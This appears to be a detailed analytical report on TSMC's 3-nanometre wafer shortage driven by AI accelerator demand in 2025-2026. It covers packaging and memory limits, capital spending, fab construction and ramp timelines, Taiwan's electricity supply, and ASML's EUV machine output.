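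Making 10% more AI accelerators in 2025 would have taken about 38,000 more processor wafers, only 1% of world output at 3 and 5 nanometres, but about 9% of all CoWoS packaging capacity and 9% of all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four AI chip designers were already using 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter, so TSMC could then have found the extra wafers much more easily than the packaging.

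AI chip designers could also afford to outbid other customers. Epoch AI estimates that they spent $52 billion on chip components, with only 13% going to processor wafers and 60% to HBM. If TSMC had doubled the price of those wafers, an accelerator's components would have cost 13% more on average.

Epoch AI's conclusion therefore holds for early 2025, but the evidence for it is that packaging was almost fully used, not that AI's wafer share was low. Later in the year, TSMC expanded its CoWoS lines, and the four designers' share of that capacity fell to 84% in the fourth quarter, while their share of HBM reached 97%. Memory had probably become the tighter limit by then, although Epoch AI cautions that its HBM figure for the quarter depends heavily on how it treats Nvidia's inventory.

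Bajarin still called CoWoS packaging the binding constraint in January 2026, with demand 15 to 20% above supply. He also estimated that TSMC had 20 to 25% fewer wafers than it could have sold, a shortfall large enough to fill three or four new fabs. Both shortages could exist at once because the wafer estimate covers all of TSMC's customers, including phone makers, who also wanted more wafers.

The shortage differed between the two nodes. Even if every AI wafer in Epoch AI's estimate had come from the 5-nanometre family, AI chips would have used only 16% of that node's output. At 3 nanometres, Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more wafers than all four AI designers combined. TSMC was already converting some 5-nanometre capacity to 3 nanometres, which suggests that supply was tighter at the newer node even before most accelerators had moved to it.

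## 2026: the shortage of 3-nanometre wafers

In 2026 the main families of AI accelerators moved from TSMC's 5-nanometre lines to its 3-nanometre lines, which until then had mostly made phone and PC processors. In June, Wei said that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply and called the year's growth "insane" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips took more than half of that year's 3-nanometre wafers.

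### Why AI chips reached 3 nanometres together

TSMC's 3-nanometre family first brought in revenue in 2023. Apple used it for the iPhone's A17 to A19 processors and the Mac's M3 to M5, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel also made phone or PC chips on it. According to Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered. The next version, N3E, needs EUV machines for far fewer layers, which made it cheaper, and more customers adopted it.

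Those early problems gave designers of very large dies a good reason to wait. Nvidia kept the H100 and Blackwell on customised 5-nanometre processes. By 2026 the 3-nanometre process was mature, while 2-nanometre chips had entered high-volume production only at the end of 2025. That probably explains why several companies chose 3-nanometre for their next accelerators.

| Chip | Process | Production |
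|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | N3E | Began in 2025, with much higher volume in 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P, a refinement of N3E | Rising during 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera (CPU) | N3P | Alongside Rubin |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | First wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| AMD MI350X | N3 family | Already under way before 2026 |
| AMD MI400 | N3 for supporting dies, N2 for computing dies | After the MI350X |

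Networking chips moved to 3 nanometres at the same time, including Nvidia's NVLink 6 and Spectrum 6 switches and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Rubin's faster network connections, which carry 1.6 terabits a second for each GPU, also need 3-nanometre signal processors in the optical links. Wei said on TSMC's July call that CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators all use the same leading-edge technologies, and that the company works with customers to keep the numbers of each in balance. AI agents were also increasing demand for CPUs.

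Nvidia had moved only part of its production to 3 nanometres by then. Chiam and colleagues expected it to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, which meant that much of its demand for 3-nanometre wafers was still to come.

### AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They count accelerators, the CPUs that run beside them and networking chips. Phone and PC processors take most of the rest.

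Epoch AI's figure of 12% for 2025 covers only accelerators and is a share of world output at both 3 and 5 nanometres, so the two numbers don't mean that AI's share grew fivefold.

TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) put TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, citing supply-chain sources. That is about 2 million a year, and at a 58% share AI chips would use roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million of them. If TSMC also makes as many 5-nanometre wafers as in 2025, about 2.2 million, AI's 3-nanometre wafers alone would make up 27 to 29% of the combined total. Blackwell's 5-nanometre wafers would add to that share. AI's share of the two nodes combined has therefore probably more than doubled, although some of the increase comes from counting CPUs and networking chips.

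This estimate is higher than the 700,000 to 840,000 wafers that TSMC's demand forecast implies for accelerators in 2026 at all advanced nodes. CPUs and networking chips may explain the difference, or SemiAnalysis may assume a smaller total output than TechNode's sources do.

The 86% share for 2027 depends partly on phone makers leaving the 3-nanometre node. Many plan to move their processors to 2 nanometres, which would raise AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers even if phone makers bought just as many wafers at the newer node. If 3-nanometre output stayed flat, going from 58% to 86% would give AI chips about 1.5 times as many wafers. Taking all the remaining wafers would then increase that number by only another 16%.

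### Why TSMC had too little capacity

Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build. The 3-nanometre lines running in 2026 therefore depended largely on what TSMC had spent by 2024.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | about $66 billion over the two years |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
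| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion |

The first two rows come from spending totals TSMC gave in January 2026, which were $167 billion over five years and $101 billion over the last three. Spending in 2023 and 2024 was slightly below the average for the previous two years, even though the AI boom had started. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC's spending did not exceed its previous peak until 2025.

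TSMC had reasons for caution in those years. In 2021, when demand was very strong, it planned to spend $100 billion over three years, as an analyst recalled on the April call. It spent about $96 billion. Demand for chips outside AI then weakened and, by Wei's account, did not bottom out until 2025.

TSMC's capital spending has also tended to follow its revenue. It was about a third of revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 budget is about 35% of expected revenue. A company that invests a steady share of its revenue spends the most on expansion after customers are already buying more, and the new fabs open years later.

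TSMC's usual planning made 3-nanometre capacity even tighter. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches a target, then builds for the next one. It also gives the newest node priority for land in Taiwan, because the first production lines need to work closely with its research staff. When AI chip designers moved to 3 nanometres, much of the new investment was going into 2 nanometres. In April TSMC said it would make an exception and build more 3-nanometre fabs, but none will start production before 2027. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the immediate limit, since TSMC had nowhere to install more machines.

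TSMC's larger budget for 2026 will not increase wafer capacity proportionately. The company says each unit of 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more than one at 3 nanometres. When TSMC raised the budget in July, Wei cited growing demand first and higher machine prices second. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. To reach the low end of its budget, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $15.7 billion in the second quarter.

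### How TSMC judged its customers' forecasts

On TSMC's January call, an analyst asked Wei whether AI was a bubble. "I'm also very nervous about it," he replied, adding that careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster" for the company. He had spent three or four months questioning TSMC's customers and the cloud companies they supply. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich". The companies also told him that they had begun arranging electricity five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck.

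TSMC can't plan capacity just by adding up its customers' requests. Wei said in July that he believes each customer, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose three chip designers compete to sell 100,000 accelerators, and each honestly expects to win half the orders. Together they will ask TSMC for enough wafers to make 150,000. If TSMC built enough capacity to meet all three requests, a third of it would sit idle.

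TSMC therefore compares customers' requests with its own estimate of the whole market. It also checks whether data centres will be ready, so that the chips don't end up in storage. In July, Wei mentioned checking buildings, locations and racks. By October, TSMC was sending staff to inspect construction and power supplies at American data centres, according to 张's transcript of that month's call.

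The forecasts were still too low, and TSMC raised them throughout the year:

| Earnings call, 2026 | Expected revenue growth in 2026 | Capital budget for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April | above 30% | high end of $52–56 billion |
| July | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October | about 44% | $60–64 billion |

For TSMC, building somewhat too little capacity can be safer than building too much. If AI spending collapsed, TSMC would be left with half-empty fabs and would still bear the cost of their machines. In a shortage it loses some sales, but its existing lines stay full and highly profitable, and AI companies bear much of the loss from the missing chips. This doesn't prove that TSMC held back deliberately, and it raised its budget once it was convinced that demand was real.

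Competition limits how long TSMC can benefit from a shortage. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. But customers can't switch quickly. Wei estimated that designing a complex chip for a new process takes two to three years, and reaching high-volume production takes another one or two.

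### More wafers from the existing fabs

While it waited for new buildings, TSMC looked for ways to get more 3-nanometre wafers from the fabs it had.

The first was to convert 5-nanometre machines in Tainan, where TSMC makes most of its 3-nanometre wafers. The two nodes use many of the same kinds of machine, so conversion is much faster than building a fab. But each conversion reduces 5-nanometre capacity, which Nvidia still needs for Blackwell. TSMC hasn't said how many 5-nanometre wafers it loses for each 3-nanometre wafer it gains.

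Fabs can also share the work on a single wafer. A chip has dozens of layers, and many, such as the coarser wiring near the top, don't need the newest machines. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC has moved some of these steps to other fabs so that its 3-nanometre lines can spend more time on the steps only they can do. TSMC refers to flexible support among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre nodes.

On about 2 million 3-nanometre wafers a year, a productivity gain of 1 or 2% would add 20,000 to 40,000 wafers, as many as phone makers would free by giving up 5 to 9% of theirs. Wei said in January that a gain of this size costs TSMC nothing. Chiam and colleagues expected the 3-nanometre lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Rated capacity is a planning figure, which a fab can exceed by processing wafers faster or reducing downtime.

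TSMC also plans to close Fab 2 and Fab 5, two old fabs that process smaller wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products. It says its other fabs can serve those two fabs' customers.

These measures, together with expansion already under way, seem to have raised capacity considerably, even before any of the additional 3-nanometre fabs opened. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate that TSMC's 3-nanometre output in the last quarter of 2025 was about 385,000 to 400,000 wafers, or roughly 130,000 a month. TechNode's range for capacity in the second quarter of 2026 is 20 to 37% higher. The comparison is only approximate because the first figure estimates shipments and the second is reported capacity.

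TSMC's revenue forecast gives another rough measure of the extra output from existing fabs. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 growth from 30% in January to 44%, which adds about $17 billion in revenue. Higher prices, extra packaging and faster growth at 2 nanometres account for some of that, and Wei has said TSMC tends to forecast conservatively. The existing fabs therefore supplied at most about 11% more than expected, well short of the gap between supply and demand. In July a Deutsche Bank analyst said that he and his colleagues assumed demand at 3 nanometres and below was 30 to 50% above supply, but Wei would not give a number.

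Phone makers can free 3-nanometre wafers without selling fewer phones by moving their processors to 2 nanometres. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is hastening this move, which many phone makers had already planned. Other phone makers may keep selling older processors for longer. The move depends on 2-nanometre capacity, which was also short in September. AI chip designers will want that capacity too when they move to 2 nanometres.

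### What phone makers' wafers could add

Phone makers could also give up wafers because they expect to sell fewer phones. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that phone chip designers had ordered parts expecting phone sales to grow by a few per cent in 2026. There were already signs that high memory prices would instead reduce sales by slightly more than 10%.

Wafers were easier to reassign than in 2022, when the newest phone chips and Nvidia's GPUs used different nodes. By 2026, both had designs ready for the same 3-nanometre family. Chiam and colleagues calculated what TSMC could make if phone makers gave up part of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers they were due to use that year. The wafer counts and chips per wafer below follow from their figures.

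| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Or extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | about 5 | about 0.3 million | about 14 |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | about 6 | about 1.5 million | about 14 |

The two Rubin figures per wafer differ only because of rounding. Six GPUs per wafer is surprisingly low. If Rubin's two processor dies are about as large as Blackwell's, a wafer has room for 63 dies, enough for 31 GPUs. Getting only six would mean about 80% of the dies were unusable.

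Defects alone are unlikely to explain this. For only 20% of the dies to be free of defects, the defect density would have to be about 0.2 per cm², twice what TSMC had reached at 5 nanometres by August 2020. Nvidia would also have to discard every die with a defect, although it normally switches off the faulty blocks and sells the die.

SemiAnalysis may have included the other 3-nanometre chips that each GPU needs, which are CPUs and networking chips. But at a die yield of 50%, those chips would have to take up about 60% of the silicon, which seems too much. It may instead have counted only GPUs finished by the end of 2026. Since a wafer takes about half a year to become a finished accelerator, wafers started after the middle of the year would not count, and the average would fall from almost 16 Rubins per wafer to about eight. Adding some wafers for CPUs and networking chips could then bring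 it down to six. Chiam and colleagues give no reason for the low figure, so this is a guess.

At die yields of 50 to 70%, the reserve of 109,250 phone wafers would hold enough good dies for 1.7 to 2.4 million Rubins instead of 0.7 million. Packaging and memory might then prevent Nvidia from using all those dies, as Chiam and colleagues warn.

If AI chips use 1.1 to 1.2 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, moving a quarter of the phone makers' 437,000 wafers to AI chips would increase that supply by only 9 or 10%. Moving all of them would increase it by less than 40% and leave none for new phone processors. In 2022, by contrast, Nvidia could in principle have increased its output about a hundredfold by taking over other customers' wafers.

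A cut as large as 25% also seemed unlikely. If phone makers reduced their 3-nanometre orders in line with a 10 to 15% fall in sales, they would free 44,000 to 66,000 wafers. They would probably free fewer, because 3-nanometre processors go mainly into expensive phones, whose buyers care less about memory prices. Wei said in April that the phone and PC markets were a little softer but high-end phones were still doing well.

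### Prices and allocation in late 2026

TSMC chose not to ration wafers by raising prices until some customers dropped out. Wei said in July that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that he didn't want to squeeze them out of the market. TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometre prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. In October Wei said prices would vary with the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026).

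A 15% price rise would hardly reduce demand. It would add $3,000 to the price of a $20,000 wafer. A wafer holds about 550 good phone processors, so each would cost $5 to $6 more. A Rubin GPU would cost $140 to $190 more at die yields of 50 to 70%. Neither Apple nor Nvidia would cancel many orders over such amounts, so TSMC has to decide who gets the wafers.

TSMC says it does not "play favorites", but Chiam and colleagues describe it as a kingmaker that gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics. They argue that AI chips bring in more money because they have large dies and complex packaging, that AI has driven most of TSMC's growth, and that AI customers can commit to purchases several years ahead.

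TSMC's revenue fits either account. The third-quarter figures below appear both in 张's transcript and in 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $33.7 billion | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Share of wafer revenue: 2 nm | – | – | 3% | 8% |
| Share of wafer revenue: 3 nm | 28% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
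| Share of wafer revenue: 5 nm | 35% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| Share of total revenue: high-performance computing | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Share of total revenue: smartphones | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |

Smartphones' share fell by a third in three quarters, but in dollars the decline was small, from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. High-performance computing grew by about $13 billion over the same period, so most of AI's growth came from additional sales. These figures cover all nodes, so they would not show phone makers switching from 3-nanometre to 2-nanometre wafers. They also do not show whether phone makers wanted more wafers than they got or ordered fewer because phones were selling badly.

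Wafers brought in about 85% of TSMC's revenue in late 2025. If that share held, 3-nanometre revenue rose 63%, from about $8.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $13.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if every customer was already paying 15% more, the number of wafers would still have risen by about 42%. Revenue from 5-nanometre wafers stayed close to $11 billion in each quarter of 2026, so converting machines to 3-nanometre production had not yet noticeably reduced 5-nanometre sales.

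The shortage continued despite the growth. In September Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna, had recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity as it prepared more AI chips for production. In October TSMC was still converting 5-nanometre machines, and it decided to build another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan.

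## 2020 to 2028: how long it takes to build a fab and bring it to full output

A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, Wei said on TSMC's April 2026 call. Full output therefore comes three to five years after construction starts. On the January call, Wei had said that the record 2026 capital budget would add almost nothing to output that year and a little in 2027, and that most of the new supply would come in 2028 and 2029.

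Yet TSMC expects the 3-nanometre fab it announced for Tainan in April 2026 to start production in the first half of 2027, at most 15 months later. It can do this only if much of the work was at least well under way before the announcement.

### The steps from an empty site to full output

1. TSMC buys land, arranges water and electricity, and applies for building and environmental permits.
2. Builders lay the foundations and put up the shell. The floors have to be very rigid, because slight vibrations can spoil the patterns that lithography machines print.
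3. Contractors fit out the cleanroom with air filters, ultrapure water, power lines, and pipes for gases and chemicals.
4. Crews move in the chipmaking machines, connect each one to these supplies and adjust it.
5. Engineers run test wafers until the whole line gives the same results as an existing one. Customers check sample chips before they accept deliveries. This stage is called qualification.
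6. Volume production begins. The first wafers take months to come out, about four at 3 nanometres according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build over 15 new fabs in the coming years*.
7. TSMC adds more machines, finds the causes of defects and raises output until the fab is full.

TSMC has several fabs at different stages in Arizona, and their dates show roughly how long each stage takes. The permit, construction and installation dates come from TSMC's calls and Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

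| Steps | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and site preparation | Fourth fab: TSMC was applying for permits in January 2026 and preparing the site by July | about 6 months |
| Shell and cleanroom | Third fab: construction had begun by January 2026, and machines are due in September 2027 | at least 20 months |
| Installation and qualification | Second fab: machines began arriving in autumn 2026, and volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027 | 9–12 months |
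| Ramp to full output | Wei's general figure | 12–24 months |

These steps take at least four to five years if done one after another. Excluding the time for permits, the total is about three and a half to four and a half years, within Wei's range of three to five.

Some of the steps can overlap. TSMC has to order some machines while builders are still working on the shell, because they take longer to arrive than the building takes to finish. It can also start building a fab before deciding which technology the fab will use. In January 2026, TSMC had already started building its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, but said the choice of technology would depend on customers. By April it had chosen 3 nanometres, and it plans volume production in 2028.

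TSMC also builds large sites in phases, so that one section can produce wafers while crews install machines in the next. It is expanding 2-nanometre production this way in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Spending more can shorten each step, but crews still can't install machines in a section until its cleanroom is ready, and engineers can't qualify a line until its machines are running.

### Why the start of production adds few wafers at first

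The dates TSMC gives for new fabs mark the start of volume production, when output is only beginning to rise. A fab designed for 30,000 wafers a month, for example, might increase its output steadily from zero.

| Length of ramp | Wafers in the first 12 months | Share of a full year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 180,000 | 50% |
| 18 months | 120,000 | 33% |
| 24 months | 90,000 | 25% |

A fab that starts in the middle of 2027 would therefore supply between a quarter and half of its yearly capacity by the middle of 2028. The AI accelerators would come later, after packaging and testing.

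The 2-nanometre node shows the same delay. TSMC started production at the end of 2025 but did not list the node in its revenue breakdown until the second quarter of 2026. Its stock of finished and unfinished goods grew from 74 days to 87, which TSMC attributed mainly to the 2-nanometre ramp. In the third quarter the stock fell to 82 days as TSMC shipped more wafers, according to 张's transcript of the October call. If wafers still brought in about 85% of TSMC's revenue, 2-nanometre sales rose from about $1.0 billion in the second quarter to $3.2 billion in the third.

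TSMC's ability to bring new fabs into production, rather than demand, set the pace of this ramp. Wei said in 2025 that it was "limited by our capability to build a new fab, to ramp it up", Tom's Hardware reported.

Yield is less of a problem when a new fab uses an established process than when it introduces a new node. A new 3-nanometre fab can copy settings and machines from lines that have been running since 2022, so most of its ramp is installing machines and matching them to the older lines. Wei said in January 2026 that the defect density at the first Arizona fab, which uses a 4-nanometre process from the 5-nanometre family, was almost equal to Taiwan's.

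### Why TSMC also gives a figure of five to seven years

On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology such as A14, build capacity for it and ramp it up. A14 is the node after the 2-nanometre family. This figure includes construction and the ramp, so adding it to the three to five years he gave in April would count those stages twice.

| Question | TSMC's figure |
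|---|---|
| How soon can TSMC make more wafers with a process it already has? | 2–3 years to build, plus 1–2 to ramp |
| How soon can TSMC develop a new process and make it in large volumes? | 5–7 years |
| How soon can a customer move a complex chip to a process it hasn't used before? | 2–3 years to design, plus 1–2 to ramp |

The first row matters most for the supply of AI chips in the next few years, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon already have designs for 3 nanometres. The second matters for a competitor trying to catch up with TSMC, because it needs a working process as well as buildings and machines. The third applies to an AI company that wants to switch foundries, even if the other foundry has unused production lines. Wei said a customer had told him that choosing a process is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven.

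Development and construction also overlap. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In July 2026, A14 test memory chips already had a yield of close to 90%, and by October TSMC had started preparing capacity. If TSMC finished development before starting to build, the first A14 fab would open years later. But overlapping the two means TSMC has to commit billions of dollars before it knows exactly how well the process will work or how many customers will want it.

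Refining an existing process is much quicker. TSMC plans two further versions of A14, called A13 and A12, for 2029. A13 makes dies about 6% smaller and stays compatible with the A14 design rules, so customers can get slightly more chips from each wafer without waiting for another fab.

### Two fabs in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started construction about a year later. The first machines arrived in December 2022, and TSMC expected to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025, saying too few US workers had the skills to install equipment in a chip factory, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised schedule.

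By December 2022 TSMC had started building the second fab and planned to make 3-nanometre chips there from 2026. In January 2024 it delayed production to 2027 or 2028. It said it had not chosen a technology for the fab and that the decision depended partly on American government support. By January 2026 the building was complete, and TSMC had brought production forward to the second half of 2027 because of demand for AI chips. In October 2026 crews were installing machines, and TSMC narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027.

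| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2020 | December 2022 |
| Construction started | first half of 2021 | by December 2022 |
| First machines moved in | December 2022 | autumn 2026 |
| Volume production | fourth quarter of 2024 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| From start of construction to volume production | about 3½ years | at least 4½ years |
| From first machines to volume production | about 2 years | 9–12 months |

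TSMC expects to install and qualify the second fab's machines in about half the time it needed for the first. This seems plausible because TSMC now has a trained workforce and a working fab next door, but the schedule could still slip.

Even so, the second fab will have taken at least a year longer overall. Much of the extra time was the wait of at least eight months between the building's completion and the arrival of the first machines. If crews had begun installing the machines in January 2026 and worked at the planned pace, production could have started around the end of that year. TSMC has not explained the wait on its 2026 calls. The machines may not have been available, or TSMC may have called the building complete before contractors had finished the cleanroom.

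TSMC also adjusts its schedules to demand. When analysts asked in July for a timetable for its additional $100 billion investment in Arizona, Wei said it would depend mostly on the market and customers' needs. The Arizona dates are therefore a poor measure of how fast a fab can be built, because TSMC sometimes chose not to hurry before it was convinced that demand for AI chips would last.

### What slowed Arizona down

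Wei said at a university in Taiwan in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Every step needed a permit. Local rules did not cover many features of an advanced fab, so TSMC had to help write thousands of new rules. It brought in construction workers from other states. Arizona also lacked some suppliers, so TSMC had to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Arizona.

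Many of these problems came from being first. Later buildings can use the rules written for the first one, and suppliers have more reason to open nearby when a site has several fabs. The later phases seem to be starting faster. The first fab took about a year to go from announcement to construction. TSMC announced the $100 billion investment on 16 July 2026, and the site's fifth phase, which is part of it, was scheduled to break ground less than five months later, on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). However, TSMC may have begun planning the phase before it announced the investment.

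Permits still take time. Wei said in January 2026 that the government had helped but TSMC still had to meet all the requirements. In April he said experience had made TSMC much more confident than a year earlier that it could move quickly. Chen reported that the first fab was contributing to profits by July. This makes further expansion there easier to justify.

Training skilled workers may be harder to speed up. In January an analyst told Wei he had heard that TSMC was struggling to train engineers fast enough in both Taiwan and the United States, and asked how large the shortage was. Wei talked about construction times and productivity but did not answer the question about engineers. By October TSMC had almost 20 fabs under construction worldwide, by its own count. Experienced engineers can help with only a limited number of fabs at once, which is the kind of constraint Negele and colleagues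 had warned about.

A new location would lack much of what TSMC has gained in Arizona. In October Wei said TSMC had sent a team to Texas to look at possible sites. It was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk is planning, on condition that TSMC run it. If Musk's companies finished a suitable building first, TSMC could skip some of the construction, but it would still have to install and qualify its own process. When an analyst asked about Terafab as a competitor in April, Wei had answered that there were "no shortcuts" and repeated his figures for building and ramping up a fab.

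### Construction times in other countries

Building fabs in the United States was slow long before TSMC arrived. *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey's report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how long more than 600 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Country | Average time, 1990–2020 |
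|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| China | 701 days |
| United States | 736 days |

The differences over the whole period are modest, with the American average only about 13% longer than the Taiwanese one. But the gap widened, and for fabs built in the 2010s VerWey found an average of 918 days in the United States and 642 in Taiwan. He blamed much of this on overlapping federal, state and local permits.

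The averages cover fabs of every size and type, many of them much simpler than a 3-nanometre fab. They also leave out the time it takes to get permits before construction, so they probably understate the American disadvantage. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 1,300 days by the same measure, 40% longer than the American average for the 2010s.

TSMC started building its first fab in Kumamoto in April 2022, about a year later than in Arizona, and both fabs began volume production in late 2024. The Japanese fab took about 32 months and the American one about 42. Kumamoto was faster partly because it makes older, specialised chips that need fewer steps and no EUV machines. Japan also had many experienced builders and suppliers close to the site.

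### The new 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan

On 16 April 2026, TSMC announced that it would add a 3-nanometre fab to its cluster in the Tainan Science Park, with volume production in the first half of 2027. It had not mentioned the fab on its January call, when it said only that it was speeding up existing projects and converting 5-nanometre capacity. TSMC therefore probably made the final decision in early 2026, or at least did not want to announce it before then.

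It did not say when construction had started, but the production date allows an estimate. If the fab takes 654 days to build, VerWey's average for Taiwan, construction would have started between March and September 2025. Wei's figure of two to three years would put the start between early 2024 and the middle of 2025. On either estimate, construction began well before the announcement.

The timing of the machines supports the same conclusion. If they need 9 to 12 months, as in Arizona, they had to start arriving between January and September 2026, and a cleanroom would have to be ready by then. TSMC may have been building it for another purpose, such as a newer node, before deciding to use it for 3 nanometres. Or it may have planned a 3-nanometre fab from the start but not announced it until customers had committed to buying the wafers.

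In October TSMC announced a second additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. Wei attributed the decision to strong customer demand (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). The time from announcement to production would be 14 to 21 months, less than the Taiwanese average of about 21 and a half. Starting from bare ground would require unusually fast construction, so TSMC had probably already prepared the site or begun building.

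| 3-nanometre fab | Announced for this node | Volume production planned | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first addition | April 2026 | first half of 2027 | 8–15 months |
| Tainan, second addition | October 2026 | first half of 2028 | 14–21 months |
| Kumamoto, second fab | April 2026 | 2028 | 20–33 months |

Building at an existing site saves time. In Tainan, TSMC already has land, roads, water treatment and trained staff, and engineers can walk over from the running 3-nanometre lines when something goes wrong. A finished shell saves far more time. Based on the Arizona figures, a company with an empty cleanroom could start production in 9 to 12 months, while one that still had to build it would need at least 29 months. Building spare shells in advance would therefore let TSMC respond to demand about two years sooner and would cost much less than buying spare machines, which are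 the most expensive part of a fab.

An analyst asked Wei in April whether TSMC would build fab shells ahead of demand, since cleanroom space seemed to be holding back expansion. Wei said TSMC was speeding up both cleanroom construction and machine purchases, but he didn't commit to building shells early. TSMC has good reason to hesitate, because suitable land in Taiwan is scarce and an empty shell uses land that TSMC could need for its newest node.

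For 3-nanometre chips, TSMC took longer to decide on a new fab than it should need to build the fab and bring it to full output. It announced its first additional 3-nanometre fab 41 months after ChatGPT's release and expects production to start within 15 months of the announcement. If the ramp then takes one to two years, the fab will reach full output between early 2028 and the middle of 2029, five to six and a half years after the AI boom began. An earlier decision would have shortened this wait more than faster construction. TSMC did add other capacity in the meantime, including its first 2-nanometre fabs.

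### Electricity in Taiwan

New fabs also need reliable electricity, because even a brief power cut can ruin wafers that TSMC has spent months making. When an analyst asked Wei in January 2026 about power for AI data centres, he replied, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first." He said TSMC needed enough electricity to expand without limits.

TSMC used around 9% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023. At that share, a 20% increase in its consumption would require Taiwan to generate almost 2% more electricity, even if all other demand stayed flat. Several years of such growth would require new power stations and transmission lines. Wafers for newer nodes also take more electricity to make because they go through more steps, many of them in EUV machines that use a lot of power.

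Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Gas provided more than 40% of its electricity in 2024, and it shut down its last operating nuclear reactor in May 2025. Liquefied natural gas is hard to store in large amounts, so Taiwan depends on regular tanker deliveries.

In spring 2026, events in the Middle East threatened Taiwan's gas supplies. TSMC told investors on 16 April that the Taiwanese government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for more from other regions. TSMC was working with the state-owned utility, Taipower, and expected no disruption in the near term. It also had reserves of helium and hydrogen, which fabs use in production, and several suppliers for each.

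These assurances covered only the following weeks or months, while a fab that TSMC starts in 2026 will need power into the 2040s. Arranging new power supplies can also take longer than building a fab. If Taiwan needs the five or six years that cloud companies allowed for their data centres, the power for fabs that open in 2030 should already be in planning.

Building abroad eases the pressure on Taiwan's grid, but TSMC still wants the first production lines for each new node near its researchers in Taiwan. Overseas fabs also cost more to run. TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by close to 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next several years. Wei said in January that most of the new capacity was still going to Taiwan, where TSMC could make the fastest progress.

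## 2024 to 2028: the supply of chipmaking machines

TSMC can't make chips in a new fab until it has installed the machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes one essential kind, the EUV machine. ASML expected to ship about 65 of its standard EUV model in 2026, over 50% more than in 2025. By October it was warning that its planned increases for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand.

### What an EUV machine does and why only ASML makes it

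A lithography machine projects the pattern of one chip layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or add material to it, and the wafer returns to the lithography machine for the next layer.

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. Immersion machines, the most advanced of the older kind, shine deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Immersion machines can still print some very fine layers by splitting each one into several exposures, but that takes more steps.

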